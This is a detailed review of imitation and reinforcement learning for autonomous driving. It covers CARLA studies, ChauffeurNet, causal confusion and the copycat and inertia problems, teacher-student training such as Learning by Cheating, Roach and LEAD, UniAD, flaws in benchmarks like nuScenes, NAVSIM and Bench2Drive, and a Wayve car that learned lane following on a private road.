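Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared three drivers in the CARLA simulator. The first was a modular pipeline that labelled the road and obstacles in each image and followed hand-written rules. The second was a conditional imitation network trained on 14 hours of human driving. The third learned by reinforcement learning over the equivalent of 12 days of driving. All three trained in Town 1, in four kinds of weather. The table gives the share of trips completed on the hardest task, driving to a destination among other cars and pedestrians.

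| Driver | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 77% | 89% | 24% | 44% |
| Imitation | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

New weather made almost no difference to the imitation network, but a new town cut its success rate by more than half. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed this to the training data, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town. The modular pipeline, which was not trained end to end, had the same weakness. It lost even more in the new town, because its image-labelling network had also trained only on Town 1.

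In these figures, a trip counted as complete even if the car hit something on the way, and all three drivers could ignore traffic lights. On average, the imitation network hit another car once every 3.3 km in the training town and once every 0.6 km in the new one.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter test, NoCrash, in which any significant collision ends the trip as a failure. On empty streets in a new town and new weather, the 2017 imitation network completed 24% of trips. A much deeper network, first trained on ordinary photographs, completed 90%. Better networks had largely solved the problem of unfamiliar streets, at least for these two towns. In dense traffic, however, the deeper network completed only 24% of trips in the new town and weather, and 42% in the training conditions.

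Researchers kept working on driving in unfamiliar surroundings. In *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning*, Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed (2024) linked the separate command branches so that each could use what the others had learned, and reported more successful trips in new environments. CARLA has grown and is still in use. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a standard research platform and uses six of its towns.

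### Thirty million examples were not enough

The CARLA networks had trained on hours of driving, so collecting more was a natural response. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had about 60 days of continuous expert driving. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) puts the total at 30 million examples, although its description of the experiments gives about 26 million. A network trained only to imitate these drives still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

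ChauffeurNet planned from an overhead map of the scene instead of camera video. A separate perception system used lasers and cameras to find other road users, and software then drew the map. It covered 80 by 80 metres and showed lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds, with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians drawn as boxes. The network used this map to predict ten points of a path for the next two seconds, and a conventional controller turned the path into steering and acceleration. The network did not have to recognise anything in an image, so its mistakes were mistakes in planning.

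Bansal and colleagues made two main changes. First, they altered some of the recorded paths by moving the middle of the path up to half a metre in each direction, turning the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, and fitting a smooth curve that led back to the original path. PilotNet's shifted images used the same idea, but shifting a camera image distorts it, whereas a map can be redrawn exactly.

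Second, they added losses for bad outcomes. The loss for collisions was:

L_collision = (1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y), summed over all cells of the map

W and H are the map's width and height in cells. B(x, y) is the network's estimate of the probability that its own car will cover cell (x, y), and Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user is in that cell and 0 otherwise. If a parked car is in a cell where the estimate is 0.3, that cell adds 0.3 to the sum. A similar loss counted cells outside the road.

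The expert drivers never collided with anything, so without the altered paths, the collision loss would have been almost zero on every example once the network copied the experts closely. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, which gave the network collisions to learn from. But a network that imitated those paths would learn to crash, so for a random half of the training examples, the team switched off the imitation losses and kept only the other losses.

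They compared five versions in simulation, adding one change at a time. All five stopped at stop signs and red lights and followed lanes. The harder tests each had 20 variations:

- Passing a parked car: the final version hit the car in 10% of trials. The other four hit it in about half.
- Returning to the lane after starting off course on a bend: the version trained by imitation alone never managed it. Adding altered paths raised the rate to 50%, and the final version recovered every time.
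- Slowing down behind a slower car: the final version had trouble in two trials, where it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. A version that simply gave imitation half its usual weight did better here.

The recovery test is strong evidence that training on altered paths helped, since that was the only difference between the first two versions. The final version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues published videos of these drives but no failure rates, and they acknowledged that the network did not yet fully match conventional motion planning. It sometimes got stuck when edging past obstacles, and its view was too short for some turns from fast roads. They expected that rare and highly interactive situations would require practice in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. Researchers were still working on the underlying problem, covariate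 shift, in 2026.

### Causal confusion

A network can also fail by relying on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary networks trained on the same human driver. Network A receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same picture with the dashboard covered.

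Both networks predict the driver's braking well on recordings. Network A does so by predicting braking whenever the brake indicator light is on, because the light and braking nearly always occur together in the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so when a pedestrian steps out, the light is off and network A does not brake. Network B drives better with less information because its picture leaves out the light, and the only useful thing in it is the pedestrian.

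Testing on held-out recordings cannot reveal the mistake. When the driver brakes, the light turns on a moment later, and the driver is usually still braking then because the pedestrian is still there. The light and the braking are therefore correlated in every recording of a human driver. They stop being correlated only when the network's own actions control the light.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by giving networks the expert's previous action as an extra input. In three Atari games, they printed it as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the network with the number predicted the expert's moves more accurately than the one without it, but scored fewer points when playing. In two simple control tasks, networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did.

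Dequan Wang and others compared two identical networks driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Both drove from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path. Lower is better for every measure in the table except distance.

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
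| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Adding the path information improved the predictions but made the driving worse, as one would expect from causal confusion. However, the numbers of collisions and interventions varied widely, and the experiment did not isolate which part of the path information caused the decline.

### Finding the true causes by intervention

No amount of passive recording is certain to separate the light from the pedestrian, but an experiment can. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would not brake. De Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure:

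1. Describe each observation X as n separate factors. For Atari, a second network compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train a single policy that can work with any subset of the factors. A list G of ones and zeros marks which factors it may use, and training picks G at random for each example.
3. Let the policy act with different subsets and record its total reward each time.
4. Estimate from these results how much each factor helps or hurts, and keep the best subset.

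The policy has the form:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means that each factor is multiplied by its own one or zero. In the brake-light example, runs with the light hidden would earn more reward, so the procedure would discard the light. Thirty factors have about a billion possible subsets, which is too many to try, so step 4 estimates a separate effect for each factor.

In the two control tasks, the procedure recovered most of the lost performance after a few dozen trial runs. In Pong and the racing game Up'n Down, the resulting network performed as well as one that had never received the misleading number. A variant that used expert labels instead of reward needed far fewer labels than DAgger in the control tasks but did not work in the Atari games.

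De Haan and colleagues did not test the remedy on driving. The method depends on splitting an image into factors that each carry one kind of information, which is much harder for a street than for Pong. Some subsets of these factors would also leave out the pedestrian, so the trial runs would have to take place in a simulator. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, needed neither rewards nor an expert because they varied only the state in which a run begins. They too tested their method on simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a jointed arm.

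### Copying the previous action

The most common misleading input in driving is the driver's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this input the copycat problem. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a camera records ten frames per second. The driver brakes in 300 frames and accelerates in the next one. A policy that always repeats the previous action would be 99.7% accurate on these frames but would never drive off.

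A policy can make this mistake even without the previous action as a direct input, because it can infer that action from the car's recent path or from several successive frames. LeCun and colleagues gave DAVE no earlier frames for this reason. But leaving them out makes it harder for a network to judge the speed of other cars in traffic.

Bansal and colleagues expected the same problem in ChauffeurNet, which received the car's past positions. In the recordings, a car near a stop sign is usually already slowing down, so the network could learn to stop only when the past positions show the car slowing. The car would then never begin to slow, and would drive past every sign. To make the network use the rest of the map, they hid the past positions in half of the training examples. They then ran 20 scenarios with and without stop signs on the map, and the car behaved correctly in all of them.

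Hiding inputs at random does not always work so well. De Haan and colleagues found that it helped in both of their control tasks, though less than their own procedure did, and in only one of their three Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* proposes a remedy that targets the previous action directly. Because that action is known in advance to be the misleading factor, training needs only recordings, with no trial runs.

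### Staying stopped

In their 2019 study, Codevilla and colleagues found a related failure in networks that had no memory. Their input was one image, the route command and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped for the next moment, for example at a red light. The networks learned to link low speed with not accelerating, so once they had stopped, they often failed to start again. The researchers called this the inertia problem.

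"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" (2019) tested networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an automated expert. It counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. The additional hours were mostly ordinary driving and waiting, which strengthened the misleading link between being stopped and staying stopped without adding many new situations.

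The team kept the speed input because a network that sees only a single image needs it to decide when to brake or accelerate. They added a second task, predicting the car's speed from the image. This helped the image-processing layers detect visual cues about speed, such as a clear road ahead or the colour of a traffic light, and made the controls less dependent on the speed reading. The table shows the share of NoCrash trips completed with and without the second task.

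| Traffic | Training conditions, without | Training conditions, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Moderate | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

Speed prediction helped in every condition, most of all on empty streets in the new town, but Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that failed to start moving again after stopping.

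Chance also had a large effect on the results. The team trained the same network 12 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and success in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained on photographs reduced that figure to 38%, and the figure for empty streets from 23% to 4%. One network often ran into other cars, while another that differed only in these random choices often stopped for no reason. A single training run is therefore weak evidence that one method drives better than another.

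The studies of causal confusion, copying and inertia used networks far smaller than the driving systems of 2025 and 2026, so they can't show how often today's systems fail in the same ways. Researchers have since studied whether scale reduces causal confusion in agents that play games. Driving networks such as SafeDrive still lose points for going too slowly, but the cause could be caution rather than inertia.

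### How little prediction error revealed

All of these failures are hard to detect with recordings alone. For example, on 10,000 recorded situations, the version of ChauffeurNet trained only by imitation predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version, even though the final version drove far better.

Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks in CARLA for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), varying the amount of data, the design and the training method, and tested each network at 11 stages of training. The networks controlled only the steering, while the automated expert controlled the speed. The table shows how strongly each measure of steering error correlated with the share of trips completed in a new town. A value of 1 would mean that lower error always went with proportionally better driving, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

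| Steering error measured by | Recordings used | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with steering disturbances | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Front and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Error relative to the size of the turn | Front camera | 0.64 |

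The first row shows the usual method at the time. A correlation of 0.39 means that squared error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39²). The correlation doubled when the recordings included side cameras, whose views resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. A good driver has to respond correctly to such views.

Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The one that crashed made a brief, large error in a turn, which hardly changed its average. The direction of errors should matter too. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with its heading one degree too far left drifts about 1.7 metres in ten seconds, while errors that alternate between left and right mostly cancel out. Codevilla and colleagues therefore expected that adding up errors over several steps would predict driving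 better than the plain absolute error, but it did not.

The relative measure was more useful than squared error for choosing a network. It counts a steering prediction as wrong if it differs from the expert's steering by at least a set fraction, such as 10%. The network that scored best on this measure was also the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 6 of 12 for squared error.

These correlations cover only the half of the networks with the lowest error on each measure. Leaving out the worst networks narrows the range of errors, which can make a correlation look weaker than it is across all of them. The study was also done almost entirely in simulation, and on real dashboard-camera recordings the researchers could compare only the networks' predictions. The best and worst of three networks had similar accuracy over all frames (83% and 78%) but differed much more in turns (51%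 and 32%), so the overall average hid where they differed most.

Later work, including the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, confirms that the choice of measure matters. Researchers also came to doubt path error as a measure on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, because a network can predict much of the path in those drives from the car's speed and recent motion.

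## Better teachers, joint training and better tests for driving networks, 2019–2026

From 2019 onwards, researchers trained driving networks with automated teachers, which can label any situation a network gets into in a simulator. These teachers supplied examples of recovering from mistakes, which recordings of human drivers lack. Researchers also trained perception and planning together, and designed tests that are harder to pass without using the cameras.

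### Learning by Cheating

A network that drives from camera images has to learn both to recognise what is on the road and to decide how to respond. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) separated these tasks. They first trained a teacher that "cheats" by using privileged information from the CARLA simulator, then trained a camera-based student to copy it.

The teacher takes as input an exact overhead map of the car's surroundings, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It outputs a series of waypoints, the positions the car should drive through next. It learned by behaviour cloning from four hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot, a hand-written program. The team shifted the maps by up to a metre and rotated them by up to five degrees, so the teacher also learned to return to its lane.

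The student receives the image from one front camera, the car's speed and a route command. It trains to bring its waypoints close to the teacher's:

L(θ) = E[ Σ | T(f(I, v; θ)ᶜ) − f*(M, v)ᶜ | ], summed over the four commands c

Here f is the student, f* is the teacher, I is the camera image, M is the exact map at the same moment and v is the speed. T converts points in the camera image into positions on the ground.

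The student first trains on the autopilot's recordings, then drives in the simulator while the teacher labels every situation it reaches. This is DAgger, with the teacher in place of a human expert. The teacher also supplies waypoints for all four commands at once, so in the middle of a left turn the student also learns what to do if it suddenly has to turn right.

The table shows the share of trips completed on empty streets in a new town and new weather.

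| How the student trained | Trips completed |
|---|---|
| Copying the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copying the teacher, one command at a time, on recordings | 16% |
| The same, plus situations the student reached | 64% |
| Copying the teacher for all four commands, on recordings | 96% |
| All four commands, plus situations the student reached | 100% |

The improvement came from the extra labels, which a fixed recording can't provide. Using a teacher did not help by itself. The 20% for direct copying is also lower than it needed to be, because the recordings lacked the steering disturbances that earlier imitation networks had relied on.

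Chen and colleagues also tried a more modular design, in which one network predicted the overhead map from the camera image and another drove using the predicted map. It completed at most 62% of the trips in the new town and weather. Slightly unfamiliar views produced wrong maps, which made the driving network fail. But this design never trained on situations from its own driving, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the task.

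On the stricter NoCrash test, in dense traffic in a new town and new weather, the student completed 85% of trips. Codevilla's network from earlier in 2019 completed 67% in the same version of CARLA but had completed only 24% in its original test, so results depend heavily on the simulator's version. Pedestrians did not work properly in the version where the student completed 85%. In the next version, where they did, the student completed only 39%, the teacher 45% and the autopilot 59%. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would therefore have failed on more than half of the trips.

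### A teacher trained by reinforcement learning

In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) tried to raise this limit with a teacher called Roach. Roach also used an exact overhead map, but it learned by trial and error with PPO, the method used for OpenAI Five, and needed no demonstrations. Training took about 10 million steps, or roughly a week on one graphics card.

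With a basic version of PPO, the car learned to stand still, since moving often ended in a penalty. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective. If a drive ended in a collision or a red-light violation, the term pushed the policy's choices in the last 100 steps (10 seconds) towards braking. If the car got stuck, it pushed them towards accelerating.

In dense traffic in a new town and new weather, Roach completed 83% of trips and the team's improved autopilot completed 81%. But Roach's driving score, which also penalises infractions, was much higher (90 against 70). The autopilot was so cautious at junctions that it often missed the green light and then drove through on red.

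Roach's student used a single camera and learned from the actions Roach chose, the probabilities Roach gave to other actions, and the values in one of Roach's internal layers. The overhead map looks the same in rain and sunshine, so learning from these internal values helped the student drive in unfamiliar weather. The table shows driving scores in moderately busy traffic in a new town and new weather.

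| What the student copied | Driving score |
|---|---|
| The autopilot's actions | 43 |
| Roach's actions | 66 |
| Roach's action probabilities | 79 |
| Roach's action probabilities and internal values | 88 |
| Roach itself, for comparison | 96 |

Part of the first improvement arose because this version of CARLA drew puddles incorrectly, and the reflections often made the autopilot's student stop. The student in the fourth row also had a slightly different design. Even so, the table suggests that one network can teach another more through its probabilities and internal values than through its choices alone.

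### TransFuser

*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) combined camera images with data from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The camera gives only indirect evidence of distance, but it shows the colour of a traffic light, which lidar cannot detect. The network became the basis of many later systems.

TransFuser merges three camera images into one wide view and arranges the laser measurements in an overhead grid covering 32 by 32 metres. Separate convolutional networks process the two inputs, and at several stages self-attention relates every region of the camera view to every region of the grid. The last stage has 22 × 5 camera regions and 8 × 8 grid regions. Earlier designs combined a laser measurement only with the part of the image that showed the same place, but driving through a junction may require relating a distant traffic light to a vehicle crossing from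 the left.

Chitta and colleagues found that TransFuser had 48% fewer collisions per kilometre than a network that matched the sensors by location. TransFuser outputs four waypoints, which a conventional controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. It uses measurements from a single moment because several earlier studies found no benefit from adding past frames, which can encourage a network to copy its previous action.

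### When the teacher knows too much

By 2025, hand-written teachers completed nearly every route in common CARLA tests, but their students still did much worse. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) traced part of this gap to information that only the teachers had.

Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. The teacher knows the pedestrian's exact position and brakes early, but the student's camera image shows only the van. The label has no visible cause, so the student may connect the braking with something irrelevant in the picture, as in causal confusion. The researchers changed the teacher and the student in several ways:

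- They removed road users and traffic lights from the teacher's input if they were outside the student's view.
- The old teacher knew every vehicle's exact speed and could pass with almost no margin. The new one brakes for nearby hazards even when it predicts no collision, and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When turning across traffic, it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.
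- The teacher follows a detailed route, whereas the student received only one target point, which could be far ahead or in the next lane. The student often steered straight at this point and ignored the traffic. The researchers gave it the previous, current and next points, and added this information earlier in the network so that it could be related to the scene.

The next table shows the driving scores as these changes were made one after another. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km each, and Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 metres long.

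| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher and student | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Teacher adapted to the student's sensors | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point added earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The new teacher drove about as well as the old one, so the first improvement came from demonstrations that were easier for the student to copy. This improvement was far larger on the long routes, where a student has more chances to make mistakes. The gain from the final step on Longest6 v2 was smaller than the variation between training runs.

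The changes also made the student leave its route more often, because it no longer used the target point to return after drifting. These corrections had hidden some of the effects of covariate shift.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a larger network, TransFuser v6, on 73 hours of the new teacher's driving. With cameras, lidar and radar it scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive, and a smaller version with cameras alone scored 91.6. The best earlier published result was 86.8, also with cameras alone. But in a large town absent from the training data, on routes averaging 12 km, TransFuser v6 completed only 40% of the distance and had a driving score of 3.5. The old hand-written teacher scored 36.3 there. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to compounding errors in behaviour cloning. Unlike the teacher in *Learning by Cheating*, theirs did not label situations from the student's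 own driving.

### UniAD and joint training

All of these students copied a teacher in simulation. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead used recordings of real traffic and asked which other tasks a network should learn to plan well. Their system, UniAD, is the standard example of joint training with readable intermediate outputs, and Guan and colleagues consider it a conceptual turning point.

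UniAD's modules exchange queries, which are lists of numbers that each represent something such as a vehicle or a lane. A bounding box contains only an object's position and size, while a query can also carry information about its surroundings and about how uncertain the detection is. The system works as follows:

1. An encoder converts images from several cameras into an overhead grid of features.
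2. TrackFormer detects road users and keeps a query for each one from frame to frame until it disappears. It also has a query for the car itself.
3. MapFormer identifies lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
4. MotionFormer predicts several possible paths for each road user. It relates each one to the other road users, to the map and to the place it seems to be heading for.
5. OccFormer predicts which cells of the grid will be occupied at each future moment, and by which road user.
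6. The planner combines the car's own query with a command to turn left, turn right or keep forward. It consults the overhead grid and outputs waypoints.

A further step, which Hu and colleagues designed by hand, adjusts the waypoints to avoid collisions. It looks for a path τ close to the network's plan τ̂ but away from cells that OccFormer expects to be occupied. In simplified form, it minimises:

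cost(τ) = a · |τ − τ̂|² + b · Σ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The sum covers the occupied cells near the path at each moment, and d is the distance from the car's planned position to each cell. The constants a and b set the importance of each part. If σ is 1 metre, a cell 1 metre away adds 0.61 to the sum and one 3 metres away adds only 0.01. The path therefore bends around close obstacles and otherwise stays near the network's plan.

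The team first trained the tracking and mapping modules, then the whole system, using separate labels for each module and for the plan. If the planned path would hit a cyclist, an engineer can check whether TrackFormer failed to detect the cyclist, MotionFormer mispredicted the cyclist's movement, or the planner did not account for a correct prediction.

Hu and colleagues also ran ablations, comparing versions of UniAD with and without certain parts, and concluded that coordinating the tasks improved planning. But they measured planning with the open-loop nuScenes test, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that UniAD had no closed-loop results. The ablations are therefore evidence that the added tasks improve plans for recorded scenes, but not that they make a car drive better. Each added module also brings its own labels, so an improvement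 may come from the extra information rather than from joint training.

*UniTeD* (2026) compared joint and separate training of perception and planning more directly, and joint training scored 2.8 points higher out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark. This supports joint training, but NAVSIM checks only four seconds of driving at a time.

### How the nuScenes test lost credit

The usual planning test on nuScenes measures path error over the next three seconds and checks whether the planned path would have hit anyone. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that a network could do well on this test without camera images.

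Zhai and others reported this with a small network called AD-MLP. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) followed with Ego-MLP, which used little more than the car's ego status, in *Is Ego Status All You Need*. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists Ego-MLP's results beside those of UniAD. Ego-MLP's average path error was 0.35 metres, against 0.66 for UniAD, and its planned paths led to collisions in 0.37% of cases, against 0.62%.

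The car's speed explains much of this. A car that keeps driving at 10 metres per second will be 30 metres further on after three seconds. A network that knows the speed to within 0.1 metres per second can predict that distance to within 0.3 metres. It can also use the car's acceleration and rate of turn to predict many gentle changes in speed and direction. Predictions from these inputs fail when the driver is about to react to something new, such as a pedestrian stepping out, but such moments are rare and hardly affect the average.

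A low path error on nuScenes is therefore no evidence that a network uses its cameras, though UniAD may still have used them.

The collision figures have problems too, because research groups calculate them differently. UniAD's method represents the car as a coarse box that does not turn with it, while Li and colleagues used the car's true outline. Look compared UniAD's planner with a hand-written one and found that changing the method reversed their ranking. The hand-written planner had more collisions than UniAD's by the coarse method (0.75% against 0.28%) but fewer by the stricter one (0.14% against 0.53%). Most of the collisions that the coarse method counted for the hand-written planner came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the method misplaced the box.

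### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM also starts from recordings of real traffic, but it scores a plan by its simulated outcome instead of its distance from the human driver's path. The network plans four seconds of driving, and a simulation moves the car along that plan while the other road users follow their recorded paths. According to *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026), a plan scores zero if the car hits a moving road user, leaves the drivable area or goes in a clearly wrong direction. Otherwise, its score out of 100 depends on progress, comfort and how close the car came to a collision.

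On NAVSIM, a network given only ego status averages 65.6, compared with 83.4 for UniAD and 94.5 for human drivers. Using the cameras therefore clearly raises the score, although a network without them still scores surprisingly high.

In Bench2Drive, which is a closed-loop test, other vehicles can react to the network's car. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a penalty of 0.7 for running a red light. If a car completes 80% of its route and runs two red lights, its score is:

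80 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 39.2

The car still receives some credit after breaking the rules, whereas a single collision in NAVSIM reduces the score for that scene to zero. But NAVSIM never tests whether a car can recover from a mistake over the next minute. NAVSIM v2 partly addresses this with artificial images of the view from positions near the end of the plan.

Multiplying the penalties can give a car a higher score for stopping partway through a long route than for finishing it. Suppose a car runs one red light per kilometre on a 10 km route. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8. If it stops after 3 km, it scores 30 × 0.7³, or about 10.3. Researchers therefore also use a version of the score that takes distance into account.

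A high average can also hide frequent failures. TransFuser v6 scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive but completed only 86.8% of the routes without an infraction, although each was only about 150 metres long. Routes completed without an infraction score 100, so the other 13.2% must have averaged about 64.

Nguyen and colleagues' score of 95.2 was a record when they published it. In May 2026, Sural and Rajkumar reported that DriveSafer scored 90.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, the highest of the 14 methods they compared. The two scores measure different things, so comparing them does not show which system drives better.

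### Catastrophic failures and rule-based planners

Sural and Rajkumar studied the scenes in which DiffusionDrive, a leading network, scored zero on NAVSIM. They call these catastrophic failures. DiffusionDrive starts from typical driving paths with random noise added and refines them in two steps. It averaged 88.1 but scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, or 5.4%. In some of these its planned path left the road, and in one the car would have hit pedestrians who were crossing.

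DriveSafer adds training penalties for leaving the road, getting too close to other road users and moving abruptly. While driving, it generates slight variations on its planned path, checks them against a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest. This reduced the number of zero scores to 340. Without the zero scores, DiffusionDrive averages about 93.1 and DriveSafer about 92.9, so DriveSafer's higher overall score came entirely from having fewer of them.

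Most of the improvement was in staying on the road. The number of plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, but the score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. DriveSafer's safety check depends on a detailed map and the car's exact position, so the comparison with DiffusionDrive is not quite fair.

Sural and Rajkumar write that even simple rule-based planners can easily avoid failures like these, but they did not test any. Look tested the idea six months later with a different network, UniAD. He built 16 planners by combining four textbook methods for finding a path with four for choosing the car's movement along it. Each replaced UniAD's planner but left its perception unchanged, so any difference in driving came from the planning.

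The tests used HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that draws realistic images from recordings of real streets and inserts additional cars. Its score also runs from 0 to 100. Nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's planner, which scored 32.0. The best scored 41.8. It searches for a path the car can physically follow around standing obstacles, then adjusts speed and steering to avoid the predicted positions of moving cars. It hit the standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner hit it in 31.

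Caution explains only part of the textbook planner's advantage. It started more slowly, but its advantage was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed. It did benefit from HUGSIM's lack of a penalty for driving in the oncoming lane.

These results don't support the word "easily". UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 scenarios. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of them but hit a car in 131. The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's predictions did not include that movement. WA-JEPA, a newer learned system, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than any of the textbook planners. UniAD is also an older network, so the test doesn't show how rule-based planners would compare with DiffusionDrive.

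*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that in NeuroNCAP, a crash-test simulator, DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user beforehand in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a collision. The figure for a second network, SparseDrive, was almost the same. Better detection alone would therefore have prevented few of these crashes. But a network can detect a car and still mispredict where it will go, so the fault does not always lie in the final choice of path.

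Learned and rule-based planning can also work together. nuPlan is a closed-loop benchmark that gives planners the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map. Look lists nuPlan scores of 89.9 for Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, and 92.8 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based one. Diffusion Planner scored 94.3 when an added rule-based step refined its plans.

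## Reinforcement learning and self-play for driving, 2018–2026

Roach, the 2021 teacher network, learned to drive by trial and error, but only in a simulator that supplied an exact map of the traffic. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) had already described a real car that learned to follow a lane by trial and error, using a single camera's images.

### Trial and error on a private road

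The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, belonged to the British company Wayve. Its network received the camera image, the car's speed and the steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. An attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward depended on how far the car had travelled without help.

DQN, the Atari agent, compared the values of at most 18 actions, but a steering angle can take any value within a range. Kendall and colleagues therefore used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients), which trains two networks. The actor, π, outputs an action, and the critic, Q, estimates that action's value. If r is the reward and s′ is the next situation, the critic's target is:

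y = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

The actor learns to output actions to which the critic assigns higher values. The program added random noise to the actor's outputs to make the car explore. Stronger noise gave more varied experience but made the car harder for the safety driver to predict.

The table shows the best result for each policy on a 250-metre stretch of private road.

| Policy | Training | Interventions | Metres per intervention |
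|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 | 22.7 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 attempts, 37 minutes | 1 | 143.2 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 attempts, 15 minutes | 0 | No interventions |

For the last policy, another network compressed each image into a short list of numbers from which it could rebuild the image. This left the driving policy with far less to learn from its few attempts.

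The 15 minutes do not include choosing the training settings, which the team did beforehand in a simulator. The team also tested the car on the road where it had trained. The experiment shows that a car can learn to follow one lane very quickly, but provides no evidence about other roads.

### Why the method does not extend to city traffic

At first, a learning car makes many mistakes. With random actions, Wayve's car needed an intervention about every seven metres. A safety driver can correct such errors on a quiet road at up to 10 km/h, the speed at which Wayve's program ended an attempt. In a city, the car would swerve towards other vehicles and pedestrians, and the driver would have to stop it in time every time. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls closed-loop training on real roads the most realistic option but an unsafe one.

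Wayve's car did not learn to handle traffic. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team could discard the attempt and restore the network to its earlier state.

Important events also become rarer as a car improves. Kendall and colleagues point out that fewer interventions mean a weaker training signal. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a human rate of about one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. At that rate, a car driving day and night at an average of 30 km/h would crash about once every 34 days.

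### Imitation with a safety reward

Waymo had far more data on city driving than Wayve and could replay it in simulation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. Its policy received the positions of vehicles, points along the road, traffic lights and the route as input, rather than camera images.

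They trained it to maximise a combination of reward and imitation:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ · E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first average covers the policy's own simulated drives, and the second covers recorded human actions. The constant λ sets the weight of the imitation term. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but it has to rely mainly on the reward in situations that people rarely get into.

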